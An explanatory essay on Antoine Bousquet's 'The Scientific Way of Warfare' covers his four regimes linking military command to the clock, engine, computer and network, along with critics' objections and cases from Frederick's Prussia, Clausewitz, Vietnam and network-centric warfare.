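# Antoine Bousquet's "The Scientific Way of Warfare" and its four regimes of military order

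## What does the book claim about science and armies?

In *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, Antoine Bousquet, a political scientist at the Swedish Defence University who studies military technology and the history of science, traces how Western armies have organised and commanded themselves from the seventeenth century to the present. He argues that in each period their methods resembled the leading science of the day, and especially the machine that people then used as a model for almost everything else. Frederick the Great of Prussia drilled his soldiers to move like clockwork in a century when educated people pictured the heavens as a clock. Two hundred years later, American planners tried to run a war as a problem in information processing.

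Bousquet (2007) first made the argument in *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. The book followed in 2009 and a second edition in 2022. Phil Clare, a former RAF logistics officer who reviewed the second edition for the British military site Wavell Room (2022), reports that Bousquet reworked the whole text instead of just adding chapters. The opening argument remains, and Bousquet (2022) cites the same authorities in much the same order, but one small change makes the claim bolder. In the thesis, Bousquet wrote that armies that kept their order while breaking up the enemy's had "almost invariably" won, and in the second edition he dropped "almost".

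The bigger change is in Bousquet's view of networked war. In 2007 he thought this new way of war might be struggling to emerge. In *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war* (2022), a Swedish Defence University interview about the second edition, he wondered whether any state could have a networked army, since states are hierarchies and an army without a hierarchy might stop obeying the state. He also extended the history to robotics and artificial intelligence.

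### Order, chaos and who decides

A state uses force to get something, so it needs some idea of what that force will do. Battle makes this very hard to predict. Units scatter, and a general whose army has dissolved into a free-for-all can no longer influence the outcome. Bousquet therefore sees the practice of war as an effort to impose order on chaos. He compares war to science because he thinks scientists make a similar effort when they look for patterns in noise.

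In the thesis's conclusion, Bousquet also describes a limit to the comparison. A physicist can assume that a law of nature will continue to hold, but a general faces an opponent who deliberately changes his behaviour and tries to wreck whatever order the general has created. He argues that attempts to make war fully predictable have mostly done more harm than good.

In practice, the question is where in an army people make decisions. Here Bousquet relies on the military historian Martin van Creveld, whose *Command in War* describes what armies do when they lack the information a task requires. They can collect and process more information, which tends to produce a larger headquarters and more channels of communication, or they can reduce how much they need. To need less, they can plan everything beforehand and drill the troops to carry out the plan by rote, or they can divide the task among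 semi-autonomous units that each handle their own part. Van Creveld thinks dividing the task has consistently worked best.

Three of Bousquet's four regimes match these options fairly well: the clock matches planning and drill, the computer matches more information, and the network matches semi-autonomous units. The engine fits less well, because the industrial states of that period put whole economies under central direction while some of their armies gave more freedom to units at the front. Bousquet treats centralisation and decentralisation as two poles between which real armies move, and he does not think that history runs from one to the other. He points out that hierarchies always form, and that even a strict hierarchy leaves pockets where people have to decide for themselves.

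### The four regimes

A "regime" is Bousquet's word for a period's combination of scientific ideas, key machine and way of organising armies.

| Regime | Machine | Science | View of chaos | Form of command | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic (17th and 18th centuries) | Clock | Newtonian mechanics | Planning and drill can keep it out | The commander fixes the movements before battle; soldiers have no initiative | Frederick the Great's Prussian army |
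| Thermodynamic (Napoleon to 1945) | Engine | Thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy | It is part of war, and commanders must adapt to it | Central mobilisation of the economy, some freedom for units in battle | The Second World War, up to the atomic bomb |
| Cybernetic (Cold War) | Computer | Cybernetics, the science of control and communication | Information and feedback can correct it | Continuous control from the centre | US forces in Vietnam |
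| Chaoplexic (late 20th century onwards) | Network | Chaos theory and complexity science | New order can come out of it | Units share information and coordinate among themselves | Network-centric warfare, a US doctrine of the late 1990s (more in aspiration than in practice) |

"Chaoplexic" combines "chaos" and "complexity". Bousquet calls the scheme a "speculative periodisation" and says that no clear dates mark where a regime begins or ends. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), he described regimes as overlaying one another and gave the example of the war in Ukraine, where trenches and heavy artillery are used alongside drone swarms and cyber-attacks.

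### How the argument works

Bousquet starts by treating science and technology as one activity, which he calls technoscience, because each shapes the other. He rejects the common view that scientists discover things and engineers then apply them. In his best counterexample, thermodynamics grew out of the study of steam engines that people had already built, and nobody could now design an engine without it. He also counts social organisation as part of technoscience, since a machine does little until people arrange their work around it.

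Bousquet takes the idea of an "abstract machine" from the philosopher Manuel De Landa. It is a way of working that people can think about apart from any physical device, which lets Bousquet compare a machine with an army. The parts of a clock have no will of their own and carry out a sequence that somebody else fixed in advance, and a regiment can work the same way.

Bousquet argues that the pattern spreads through metaphor. He draws on the philosopher Max Black, who described metaphor as a way of seeing one subject through another, so that some features stand out and others drop from view. An officer who thinks of his army as a clock will notice timing and obedience but may overlook fear or hunger. Bousquet also cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued that a metaphor becomes a deeper reality once people begin to act on it. For example, if an officer drills his men as though they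 were cogs, they will come to behave rather like cogs.

Bousquet explicitly declines to "assign strict causality" to either science or war. He describes their relationship as "resonance", a term he borrows from the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. They had noticed that the image of a clockwork universe suited both theologians, who believed in a divine clockmaker, and physicists, who were looking for universal laws. Each group's way of talking strengthened the other's, and Prigogine and Stengers refused to say which had influenced the other first. In Bousquet's account, influence also ran from war to science, most obviously in the wartime projects that produced the atomic bomb and the computer.

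Bousquet objects to two kinds of history because each picks a single layer of reality and derives the rest from it. In the first, a new weapon appears and armies adjust to it. In the second, culture explains everything, as when Victor Davis Hanson credited Western victories to a civic culture dating back to ancient Greece.

Bousquet avoids calling his machine metaphors "paradigms", Thomas Kuhn's term for the framework within which scientists work until a revolution replaces it. Kuhn held that successive paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure. Bousquet avoids the term because old metaphors persist alongside new ones. Recruits still drill, long after most armies stopped wanting robotic soldiers, and the armies of the computer age kept their engines and explosives and used information to direct them better.

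Some readers have still seen Kuhn's ideas in the book. In *Does War Make Sense?*, a review of the first edition for Religion Dispatches, the writer Nathan Schneider says that Bousquet applies Kuhn's logic to war, with each paradigm cracking until the next replaces it. The mistake is easy to make because Bousquet himself uses "paradigm" loosely, including in chapter titles of both the thesis and the second edition, and his account of the computer regime's rise, dominance and "crisis" sounds a lot like Kuhn.

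### What Bousquet borrowed and what he added

Bousquet's four machines (the clock, the engine, the computer and the network) combine two earlier lists. Christopher Coker, who supervised Bousquet's thesis, had set out the clock, the steam engine and the computer in a few pages of *The Future of War* (2004). De Landa had used the clockwork, the motor and the network in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991).

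Bousquet separates computers from networks, which Coker in effect grouped together. Both handle information, but Bousquet argues that the sciences around them have very different implications for an army. The founders of cybernetics cared about stability. Their central idea was negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it has strayed from a goal and acts to reduce the gap. Military planners built this into systems that reported to a centre. Researchers in chaos and complexity were more interested in change and in self-organisation, where order arises among many parts with nobody directing them. A general who thinks in the cybernetic way will therefore want a better headquarters, while a chaoplexic thinker will want units that can manage without one.

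The split also lets Bousquet answer earlier critics of high-technology war, such as Paul Edwards and James Gibson. He accepts much of their critique of American practice in the Cold War. But he rejects the general conclusion a reader could draw from their books, that science in military hands always means central control, because he finds within science itself a line of thought that sets limits on prediction. De Landa had used chaos theory to explain the whole history of warfare, whereas Bousquet treats it as one more set of ideas that soldiers picked up at a particular time.

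### Reviewers, and the problem of causation

Military readers have mostly been friendly. Clare, in Wavell Room, calls the second edition impressive, though he found the technical detail overwhelming in places and recommends Bousquet's own advice to less theoretical readers, which is to concentrate on the final section of each chapter. The strategy writer Chet Richards, whose review of the first edition the blog Zenpundit quoted at length, translated the four regimes into the "generations of war" that he and his colleagues already used. His complaint was about one case. He thought it "a stretch" to read the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz through thermodynamics, since Clausewitz died in 1831, about twenty years before the first publications in that science. (Richards adds that Bousquet himself attributes such readings to later interpreters.)

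Schneider had broader objections. He thought that religion, like science, had given commanders a sense of order, and that Bousquet had left it out. He noticed that Bousquet exposes the failures of the first three regimes but criticises the fourth less. Bousquet had told an interviewer that the chaoplexic approach was more in tune with the nature of war and so more likely to succeed. Schneider also pointed to the jihadist networks of the 2000s, which both Bousquet and the Pentagon regarded as good at decentralised war. Their members had no connection with the complexity theorists of American research institutes, which is a problem for a history that ties ways of fighting to elite science.

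Richards's complaint and the jihadist case both lead to a more serious problem. If Bousquet makes no claim about what caused what, it is unclear what evidence could count against him.

Bousquet could answer several objections to his scheme, and each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the scheme ruling out very little. A historian might prove that slow-loading muskets worked best in volleys, so that any army equipped with them would have drilled its men whatever people believed about the universe. Bousquet could still say that drill and the idea of a clockwork universe resembled and reinforced each other. Clausewitz died in 1831, too early for thermodynamics to have influenced him, but his ideas could still resemble it. An army that doesn't fit its period may be a holdover from an earlier regime, since regimes overlap. And if jihadists organised themselves as networks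 without reading any complexity theory, perhaps networks were spreading through the whole society at the time.

Bousquet comes closest to replying in the interview with E-International Relations, where he says that science and technology do not "come first", because the surrounding culture shapes them too. He calls them a "particularly revealing lens" because of their influence and prestige in modern life. He also concedes that his own preference for mutual dependence over linear causation belongs to the age of networks he describes. He once worried that this was a fatal contradiction, but now thinks it unavoidable, since everyone thinks with the categories of their time.

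This is a fair defence of a point of view, which can be useful without being the only one. But "influence" is a causal word, and Bousquet uses others like it. In a comment reproduced in Columbia University Press' *Wired on The Scientific Way of Warfare*, he summed up the book as an account of how Western militaries have "repeatedly drawn on scientific ideas". The book therefore makes two claims. One is that armies and sciences of the same period look alike, and it is hard to see how that could be false. The other is that soldiers borrowed from scientists, which can be checked case by case because borrowing tends to leave a written record.

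In some cases, Bousquet has good evidence that science influenced military thought. The thesis quotes the French general Guibert, who complained in 1770 that military science had not yet matched Newton's achievements and set out to find tactics that would hold in every time and place. Some of the American writers behind network-centric warfare openly cited complexity theory. Where Bousquet has only a likeness between scientific and military ideas, as with Clausewitz, he is offering an interpretation, which deserves less weight.

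### Whose armies?

Bousquet explicitly limits the history to the West. He doesn't claim that Western methods are inherently better, and he argues, against Hanson, that clear Western military superiority is fairly recent. After 1945 his focus narrows further to the United States. The chapter on computers at war is about Cold War America, and the one on networks is largely about a US Department of Defense doctrine. The United States led the way in adopting computerised command, which explains this focus, but it means that one country's experience has to represent two of the four regimes.

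This matters for the causation problem because comparing countries is the obvious way to make progress on it. The Soviet Union faced the same nuclear standoff as the United States under a very different political system. A close comparison of the two might show how much of American centralisation came from cybernetics and how much from the need to keep nuclear weapons under tight control. Bousquet's material includes a smaller comparison of this kind. In the age of the engine, the German army developed *Auftragstaktik*, the practice of giving subordinates a goal and leaving the method to them. Other armies of the time applied such ideas unevenly or not at all, though they had much the same engines and the same physics. Bousquet agrees with van Creveld's conclusion that no technology determines how an army copes with uncertainty.

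## How did the clock and the engine shape armies?

In 1377 the French scholar Nicolas Oresme compared the heavens to a clock that its maker had set going and left to run. Three centuries later, in his *Principia* of 1687, Isaac Newton supplied laws that made the comparison look exact. A force changes a body's motion in proportion to its strength, and every body attracts every other with a force that depends on their masses and the distance between them. Anyone who knew the position and motion of every planet at one moment could, in principle, work out where they had been and where they would be at any other time. (Newton never used the clock comparison in his own work on motion.)

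Bousquet's thesis describes how this universe resembles a clock. Its laws are fixed. The whole equals the sum of its parts, so a student can take the mechanism apart, study each piece, and reassemble it without changing how it behaves. It could run backwards as easily as forwards, and nothing in it happens by chance. Newton's laws left out friction, which engineers had to measure case by case and add as a correction. Friction was usually small enough to ignore for planets and cannonballs, but the idea became very important once Clausewitz applied the word to war.

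### Frederick's drill

Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786, knew the clock metaphor. He wrote in 1750 that a state with perfect laws would resemble a watch whose springs all served the same purpose. He also gave refuge to Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a physician who had called the human body a watch and the soul part of its machinery. Frederick later wrote La Mettrie's eulogy.

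Frederick's soldiers were mostly professionals and mercenaries, many of whom would desert if they got the chance. Once the firing started, noise and smoke made it very hard to send new orders. Muskets were too inaccurate for aimed fire, so their effect depended on how many men fired together and how soon they could fire again. Frederick therefore removed as much individual initiative as he could, and he wanted the common soldier to fear his officer more than the enemy.

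Prussian instructors divided the handling of a musket into numbered motions. The regulations of 1743 prescribed six motions to bring the weapon down to the foot, four to extend it and thirteen to raise it to the shoulder. Schneider's review in Religion Dispatches mentions a more detailed manual from 1726, which had 76 stages for loading and firing. The men marched at 75 steps a minute, both on the battlefield and off duty, and two French officers who visited in 1786 remarked that their legs seemed to move by clockwork.

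Drill made troops fire faster. Frederick timed firing exercises with his watch, and his best troops managed up to seven blank rounds a minute. In battle they fired at most three live rounds a minute, but that was still faster than any other army of the time, even with poor muskets. Three ranks could keep up continuous fire, where armies 150 years earlier had needed ten. Drill also kept men together under fire, and marching in step let Frederick move long lines of infantry through complicated deployments.

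But the speed tired the soldiers, and a Prussian officer named von Gaudi complained that after a few hurried salvoes "you could push them over with your little finger". The larger problem was that Frederick could change almost nothing once a battle had begun, because his soldiers had practised carrying out a sequence but never making decisions. In the book's first edition, Bousquet writes that this routine left no capacity to react to what the opposing army did.

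### Did the drill come from the science?

Military drill began too early for Newton to be its source. Maurice of Nassau, a Dutch commander who died in 1625, split the loading of a matchlock into separate moves that men performed together to shouted commands, more than sixty years before the *Principia*. Bousquet knows this, and treats Frederick's army as the end of two centuries of change. The comparison with clockwork still holds, because the metaphor was older than Newton and the astronomer Johannes Kepler used it in Maurice's lifetime. But it is still possible, and simpler, that muskets required drill anyway.

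Frederick's family history makes a purely intellectual origin for the drill look even less likely. The 1726 manual and the marching step adopted in the 1730s both date from the reign of his father, Frederick William I. In 1723 Frederick William had exiled the philosopher Christian Wolff, after critics suggested that Wolff's determinism turned soldiers into automata whom it was pointless to punish for desertion. Frederick recalled Wolff in 1740, but by then much of the drill was in place. The metaphor of soldiers as machines probably did more to justify the drill and make people admire it than to produce it.

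Borrowing from science is much easier to find in military theory. Engineers laid out fortresses by geometry, and the French general Puységur claimed tactics could be "entirely geometrical" as well. Henry Lloyd, a British theorist who wrote about Frederick's wars, argued that one body of troops struck another with a force proportional to its mass and velocity. The Prussian writer von Bülow proposed that an army's power weakened with the square of the length of its line of operations, as gravity weakens with the square of distance.

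Some of these theorists did not expect war to run like a clock. Lloyd thought chance usually influenced battles more than human prudence did, and he denied that an army was a pure machine. Guibert, the general who wanted a Newtonian science of tactics, observed that every army had copied Prussian methods but only the Prussians got the full benefit, because Frederick led them himself. The mechanistic regime is therefore a better description of how officers trained soldiers than of how generals thought about command.

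### Energy and the direction of time

A clock only passes on motion that somebody has put into it by winding a spring or raising a weight. A steam engine produces motion from heat. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, showed that it can do so only because heat flows from somewhere hot, the boiler, to somewhere cooler, the condenser. In modern notation, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

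$$1 - \frac{T_{cold}}{T_{hot}}$$

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, even a perfect engine would waste nearly four-fifths of its heat.

James Joule found in the 1840s that energy can change from one form to another, and physicists concluded that the total never changes. In the 1850s Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) added the second law of thermodynamics. In a closed system, energy spreads out until it can no longer do work, and entropy measures how far this has gone. For example, when a hot cup of coffee slightly warms the room, the energy still exists, but it never flows back into the cup and nobody can use it.

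Thermodynamics gave time a direction. A film of the planets would look just as plausible played backwards, but a film of coffee cooling would not. Thermodynamics also made friction and probability part of the basic account of nature, and Ludwig Boltzmann later used probability to explain why entropy rises. Bousquet sees the same change in war, where commanders came to deal with energies they could release but only partly control.

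### From Napoleon to the atomic bomb

Bousquet starts the thermodynamic regime with Napoleon, although Napoleon's armies had no engines. Bousquet relies on De Landa, who reduces an engine to a reservoir, a difference that can be exploited, and a scheme for exploiting it. In a steam engine, these are the steam, the temperature difference, and the arrangement of the parts. In Napoleon's army, they are the mass of loyal conscripts, the hostility between nations, and flexible tactics.

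Conscription gave Napoleon a steady supply of men, many of whom believed in the cause. He divided his army into corps that spread over a wide area and could each march and fight independently for a limited time. His opponents kept their forces close together for fear of losing control of them. Napoleon accepted more uncertainty about what each part of his army was doing so that he could move faster and gather overwhelming force where he chose.

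This is good military history, but the link to thermodynamics is weak. Napoleon fought his last battle nine years before Carnot published his work on heat engines. Many of the ideas behind Napoleon's mobile army came from Guibert, who is therefore used as evidence for both regimes, for the clock because he admired Newton and for the engine because he pioneered flexible manoeuvre.

Real engines entered war with the railways. Prussia planned a strategic network as early as 1842 and used railways heavily in its wars against Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871. In 1870–71, food and fodder still made up more than nine-tenths of what the German army consumed, but by 1916, two-thirds of a British division's supplies were ammunition, engineering materials and other equipment. An army can take some of its food from the country it marches through, but shells have to come from factories,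 so governments took control of whole economies to maintain the supply.

Bousquet gives the toll at Verdun in 1916 as 260,000 dead and 450,000 injured. Ernst Jünger, a writer who fought in the war as a German officer, compared soldiers to charcoal thrown under a cauldron to keep it boiling. Tanks offered a way out of the stalemate. The British colonel J. F. C. Fuller argued that because a tank carried its own weapons and armour, its crew could attack without stopping. Aircraft extended the destruction beyond the front to whole populations. In 1945 the atomic bomb made it so great that the American diplomat George Kennan later judged total war useless for any coherent political purpose.

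In this later period the engine is mostly a tool, and its effects don't depend on anybody's metaphors. A railway can move troops whether or not their commanders understand entropy. In his interview with E-International Relations, Bousquet includes popular passions alongside industrial production, motor transport and explosives among the "energies" that armies learned to mobilise. Engineers can measure the energy in petrol or TNT, but the Napoleonic part of the regime rests largely on the energy of popular passions, which is a figure of speech.

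### Goals instead of instructions

Industrial firepower also changed command at the front. Machine guns made advancing in tight formation over open ground nearly suicidal, so men had to spread out, and a general could no longer see or direct them. In the First World War, telephone lines ran from headquarters only as far as the trenches.

The German army coped through *Auftragstaktik*, in which orders named only the goal. If a captain ordered to stop the enemy crossing a river found that the bridge he expected to defend was gone, he could move to the nearest ford without asking, because he knew the purpose of the order. German assault troops fought roughly this way late in the First World War, and tank commanders did so on a larger scale in the Second, when two-way radios helped them stay coordinated.

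Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who led the Prussian general staff in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, wrote that no plan could look with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main forces. This was the reasoning behind *Auftragstaktik*, which Bousquet regards as the logical response to Clausewitz, whose work the Germans appreciated earlier and better than most.

### Clausewitz and friction

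Clausewitz wrote *On War* for a Prussian officer class that Napoleon had humiliated in 1806, and he attacked the idea of an army that unwinds like clockwork. He objected first that such theories consider only one side. An enemy reacts, so war is a collision of two living forces. He also thought chance ran all through war and made it more like a card game than mathematics. Bousquet also cites passages in which Clausewitz describes war as an explosion or a pulse of violence that discharges and exhausts itself. An attack, for instance, loses strength as it advances, until the defender can easily throw it back.

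Bousquet's most interesting evidence is Clausewitz's idea of friction. "Everything is very simple in war," Clausewitz wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." A battalion looks like one solid piece, but it consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay, and small delays add up. An engineer can allow for friction in a machine because it occurs at a few known points, but in an army it can occur anywhere and nobody can calculate it beforehand. Bousquet concludes that Clausewitz took the word from mechanics but used it in a thermodynamic sense, because he saw disorder as part of the system itself.

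Other readers connect these military ideas to science differently. Marinus, in *Maneuverist No. 3*, written for US Marines, traces friction and the "centre of gravity" directly to Newtonian mechanics, and the explosion to chemistry. Anderson (2008), in *Comments on Bosquet and Clausewitz at Complex Terrain Lab*, broadly accepts Bousquet's reading but separates four kinds of friction: the clash of two armies, the meeting of explosive weapons, the build-up of errors inside an army, and the tension between military discipline and the passions that fighting needs. Only the explosive kind has an obvious connection with the science of energy.

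### Can resonance answer the dates?

Chet Richards's objection about Clausewitz's dates, which Zenpundit reproduced, is slightly too strong, because Carnot published his treatise seven years before Clausewitz died. But the treatise attracted little attention until another engineer, Émile Clapeyron, restated it in 1834. Clausewitz was using imagery of energy and fire long before either engineer wrote, in a letter of 1809 about mobilising the energies of every soldier so that the fire of war would leave no dead coals in the army.

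In the thesis, Bousquet describes Clausewitz as writing "on the cusp" of the science of energy, which he seemed to anticipate. He notes that Clausewitz attended physics lectures and read mathematics at a time when the theory of probability was advancing. But probability also belonged to the clockwork age. Bousquet quotes Pierre-Simon Laplace's description of a mind that could calculate the entire future as the ultimate statement of the clockwork view, and that description comes from Laplace's work on probability. The steam engine was common in Britain by then, but it can't explain the apparent anticipation either, because Bousquet says that Clausewitz neglected the new energy technologies.

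According to Bousquet, Antoine-Henri Jomini, who looked for geometric rules of victory, remained more popular than Clausewitz for at least fifty years after *On War* appeared. Officers therefore preferred a theorist of the clock for much of the age of the engine. This supports a criticism by the international relations scholar Paul Kirby in The Disorder of Things' *Damage, Unincorporated, Part One* (2011). Kirby found the periods persuasive but thought they fitted badly with the way old and new doctrines coexist.

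Bousquet answered Kirby, though not Richards, in *Damage Reincorporated* (The Disorder of Things, 2011). He conceded that his evidence was selective and that his weakest links between science and military practice were "more impressionistic" than he would have liked. He defended a modest version of the scheme, in which scientific ideas are one source of meaning among several and have only a "partial and piecemeal" effect on how people think.

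That is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem with Clausewitz. Two ways of talking can resonate only if both are in use at the same time. Frederick's drill easily meets this condition, since his contemporaries were already comparing armies, states and planets to clocks, but there was hardly any thermodynamics for *On War* to resonate with when Clausewitz wrote it.

Resonance works better for the later interpreters of Clausewitz whom Richards mentioned. The American strategist John Boyd, for example, explicitly connected friction with the second law of thermodynamics, so his borrowing is documented. Mechanics, chemistry and the experience of losing to Napoleon could account for most of the likeness in Clausewitz's own work.

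## Why did computerised control fail in Vietnam, and did networks replace it?

By 1945 the engine had given states more destructive power than they could sensibly use, and controlling that power became the urgent problem. The United States needed to detect a Soviet nuclear attack in time to respond, and to make sure nobody launched an American one by mistake. Its armed forces turned to the computer and to cybernetics, a science that grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns.

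A thermostat works by negative feedback. It compares a room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Cyberneticists thought that missiles, animals and organisations could steer themselves in much the same way. They also defined information as the opposite of entropy, so disorder came to look like a shortage of information.

Military language changed accordingly. Frederick the Great commanded, in that he gave his orders and could do little afterwards. Cold War officers spoke of "command and control", in which the commander keeps adjusting the orders as reports come back.

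### The air-defence loop

The US Air Force built the first computerised system of this kind, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), to defend North America against bombers. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to a central computer, which calculated the position and speed of many aircraft at once and displayed them on screens. Operators pointed light guns at the screens to ask for more information. The system then passed targets to interceptor aircraft or missiles. New radar data corrected the picture as the aircraft and missiles moved.

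SAGE cost between 8 and 12 billion dollars, more than the Manhattan Project. When the Air Force completed it in 1963, it was already largely obsolete because the Soviet Union had deployed long-range missiles that no interceptor could stop. But in 1962 the Pentagon had begun a worldwide command system with a similar design, which stayed in service until 1996.

Cybernetics and the need to guard nuclear weapons were both reasons to centralise. In the thesis, Bousquet adds that early computers also encouraged centralisation because they were too bulky to take to a battlefield.

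### War as a calculation

A feedback system needs measurements, and operations research, which British scientists pioneered in the late 1930s, supplied them for war. Analysts found, for example, that large convoys lost a smaller percentage of their ships than small ones. They also recommended setting depth charges to explode closer to the surface, and attacks on submarines became so much more successful that the Germans suspected a new explosive.

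Patrols and bombing raids were good problems for mathematics because they happened repeatedly, which produced plenty of data, and because the sea and the air are simpler places to fight than a town or a jungle.

After the Second World War, analysts at RAND, a think tank created by the US Air Force, moved from improving existing operations to designing whole forces. In this "systems analysis", they set an objective, listed the alternatives, and calculated which gave the most for the money. The work needed computers because the number of combinations grew quickly. Ten features with two options each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, while ten features with four options each give 4¹⁰, or just over a million.

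No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so the analysts simulated such wars and sometimes fed the results into further models as though they were data. Alain Enthoven, a RAND analyst who moved to the Pentagon, once told a general, "I have fought as many nuclear wars as you have." Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought in many such analysts and in 1962 made their methods part of the department's budgeting.

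The best analysts knew the limits of their methods. Enthoven said that every analysis involved value judgements and that the analyst's job was to show where they came in. But the models could only use numbers. When a White House aide told McNamara that the war in Vietnam was bound to fail, McNamara asked for data he could put in the computer and added, "Don't give me your poetry."

### Why the centre overloads

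Martin van Creveld, the historian on whose account of command Bousquet relies, points out that the need for coordination grows much faster than an army does. If every unit may have to coordinate with every other, $n$ units form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Ten units have 45 pairs and a hundred units have 4,950, so an army ten times as large has 110 times as many relationships to manage.

A headquarters seems to solve this, because a hundred units then need only a hundred lines to the centre. But the units can still get in each other's way, and now the headquarters has to sort out every case. Suppose instead that the army splits into ten groups of ten, and each group settles its own affairs. There are 45 pairs inside each group and another 45 between the groups, which makes 495 in all, a tenth of the original number. (Real armies never need all 4,950, since most units have no business with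 most others, but the direction of the effect is the same.)

The US Army made the problem worse in Vietnam by using highly specialised units, adding layers of headquarters and trying to run much of the war from a distance. It had one radio for every 4.5 soldiers, compared with one for every 38.6 in the Second World War, but the network was still overloaded. Intelligence about enemy positions often arrived too late to use.

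### Body counts and sensors

Vietnam had no clear front line, so commanders could not follow the war on a map. Van Creveld concedes that they could hardly have understood it without statistics. But headquarters set infantry units what amounted to production targets for enemy dead, and officers' careers depended on the results. The units did the counting themselves and reported wildly inflated figures, which made a failing strategy look successful. Control by feedback could not work when the people reporting the measurements gained from inflating them.

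The bombing of North Vietnam had a similar flaw. American strategists raised and lowered the level of violence as a signal, expecting the enemy to weigh losses against gains and negotiate. They assumed that the North Vietnamese reasoned as Americans did, and badly underestimated the enemy's determination.

Operation Igloo White, which ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost nearly a billion dollars a year, came closest to a pure feedback system. The Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and tracks that supplied communist forces in the south. The sensors picked up sound, heat, vibration and the smell of urine. A control centre in Thailand used the signals to identify targets, sent the targets to patrolling jets, and could release the bombs remotely.

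There is good reason to doubt officials' claim that the operation destroyed 90% of the equipment moving down the trail. More trucks were reported destroyed for 1970 than were believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Searchers found far fewer wrecks, and the North Vietnamese and their Laotian allies learned to fool the sensors. In 1972 North Vietnam fought major tank and artillery operations in the south, which would have been very difficult if it had been losing nine-tenths of its supplies on the way. This evidence does not establish the true success rate, but it shows that the official figure was useless as feedback.

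The operation was still running in October 1969, when General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam until the previous year, described the battlefield of the future. Computers and sensors would find and track the enemy, and automated weapons would destroy them almost at once. Westmoreland thought this battlefield was "no more than 10 years" away.

### How much did the system explain?

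In a footnote to the thesis, Bousquet concedes that the American defeat had many causes and that the war was "ultimately lost on the political battlefield". He still thinks that faith in technology led planners to overestimate what force could achieve and to neglect politics. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can rerun the war with a different command system. The narrower claim that the system misinformed the people running it is much better supported, and it doesn't depend on why the United States lost.

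Bousquet himself raises the Gulf War of 1991 as a counter-case, since a centralised American force used much the same principles as in Vietnam and crushed Iraq in a few weeks. In the thesis, he explains that Saddam Hussein fought a conventional war in open desert with a rigid hierarchy of his own. Phil Clare reports in Wavell Room that Bousquet keeps this view in the second edition, where he argues that the war merely showed that a good cybernetic regime could beat a bad one. Central control can therefore work well against an enemy who is easy to see and fights as the planners expect, but it fails against one who hides among civilians or in a forest and keeps changing how he fights.

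### Order without a centre

While the Pentagon was digesting Vietnam, scientists were using computers to study systems that didn't settle down as a thermostat does. Many of these systems are non-linear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to their causes. For example, take a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

$$x_{next} = 4x(1-x).$$

Starting at 0.400 gives about 0.30 after ten steps, while starting at 0.401 gives about 1.00. The process is deterministic, but a tiny error in the starting value ruins the forecast. This is the core of chaos theory, and it means that more information does not always make the distant future predictable.

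Complexity science looks at how order can arise anyway. An ant leaves a chemical trail that other ants follow and strengthen, so a colony can find a short route to food although no ant knows the layout of the ground. This process is called self-organisation. The route is "emergent", meaning that it comes from the colony's behaviour as a whole and you could not find it by examining one ant. The trails depend on positive feedback, in which a change reinforces itself.

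Bousquet (2008) concludes in *Chaoplexic warfare or the future of military organization* that armies need to tolerate uncertainty and even take advantage of it. An army that did this would stop trying to know everything and organise itself to work well while knowing rather little.

### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, the American strategist who linked friction with entropy, was a fighter pilot who set out his ideas mostly in briefings. He described a decision in combat as four activities: observing what is happening, orienting yourself by interpreting it using what you already know, deciding how to respond, and acting. The result gives you something new to observe.

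Boyd thought orientation was the most important part of the loop. It is where a person's experience, culture and assumptions turn raw observations into a picture of the situation, and it also influences what they notice. Boyd's main point was that people must revise this picture, sometimes by fitting a new fact into it and sometimes by breaking it up and building another. The loop otherwise resembles a thermostat, but a thermostat can't make such revisions and will keep the heating on even if somebody leaves a window open.

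Boyd supported the argument with the second law of thermodynamics, saying that a closed set of ideas becomes more disordered as the world changes and the ideas match it less. This is an analogy, since the second law doesn't apply to ideas, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it.

Boyd valued surprise, deception and speed, mainly speed in adapting, but military writers often reduced his idea to the claim that whoever completes the loop faster wins. In 2003 General Richard Myers, then America's most senior officer, described the cycle as "observe, decide, and act", leaving out orientation. An army that skips orientation makes its mistakes sooner. American commanders in Vietnam, for example, would still have been measuring the wrong thing if they had received body counts twice as fast.

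### Swarms and self-synchronisation

In the 1990s John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND proposed that small, dispersed units should fight as swarms. The units would converge on an enemy from several directions, strike, and scatter before it could hit back, then regroup for another attack. They found precedents in Genghis Khan's cavalry and in German submarine packs, which suggests that swarming needs neither digital networks nor complexity theory. It doesn't need decentralised command either, since German headquarters directed the submarine packs by radio.

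In a 1998 article, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out network-centric warfare, a doctrine that called for linking every sensor, commander and weapon so that all units shared one picture of the battle. Units that also knew the commander's intent would then coordinate themselves without waiting for orders, which supporters called self-synchronisation. Cebrowski and Garstka cited complexity theory, arguing that complicated enterprises "organize best from the bottom-up". In 2001 the Pentagon put Cebrowski in charge of its new Office of Force Transformation.

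Network-centric warfare is a documented case of soldiers borrowing from science, but Bousquet argues in his thesis that they borrowed badly. An ant colony works because each ant acts on what is around it, without any ant having the whole picture. Network-centric warfare started from the whole picture, with Cebrowski and Garstka wanting information to approach complete accuracy with no delay. That sounds much like what Westmoreland wanted.

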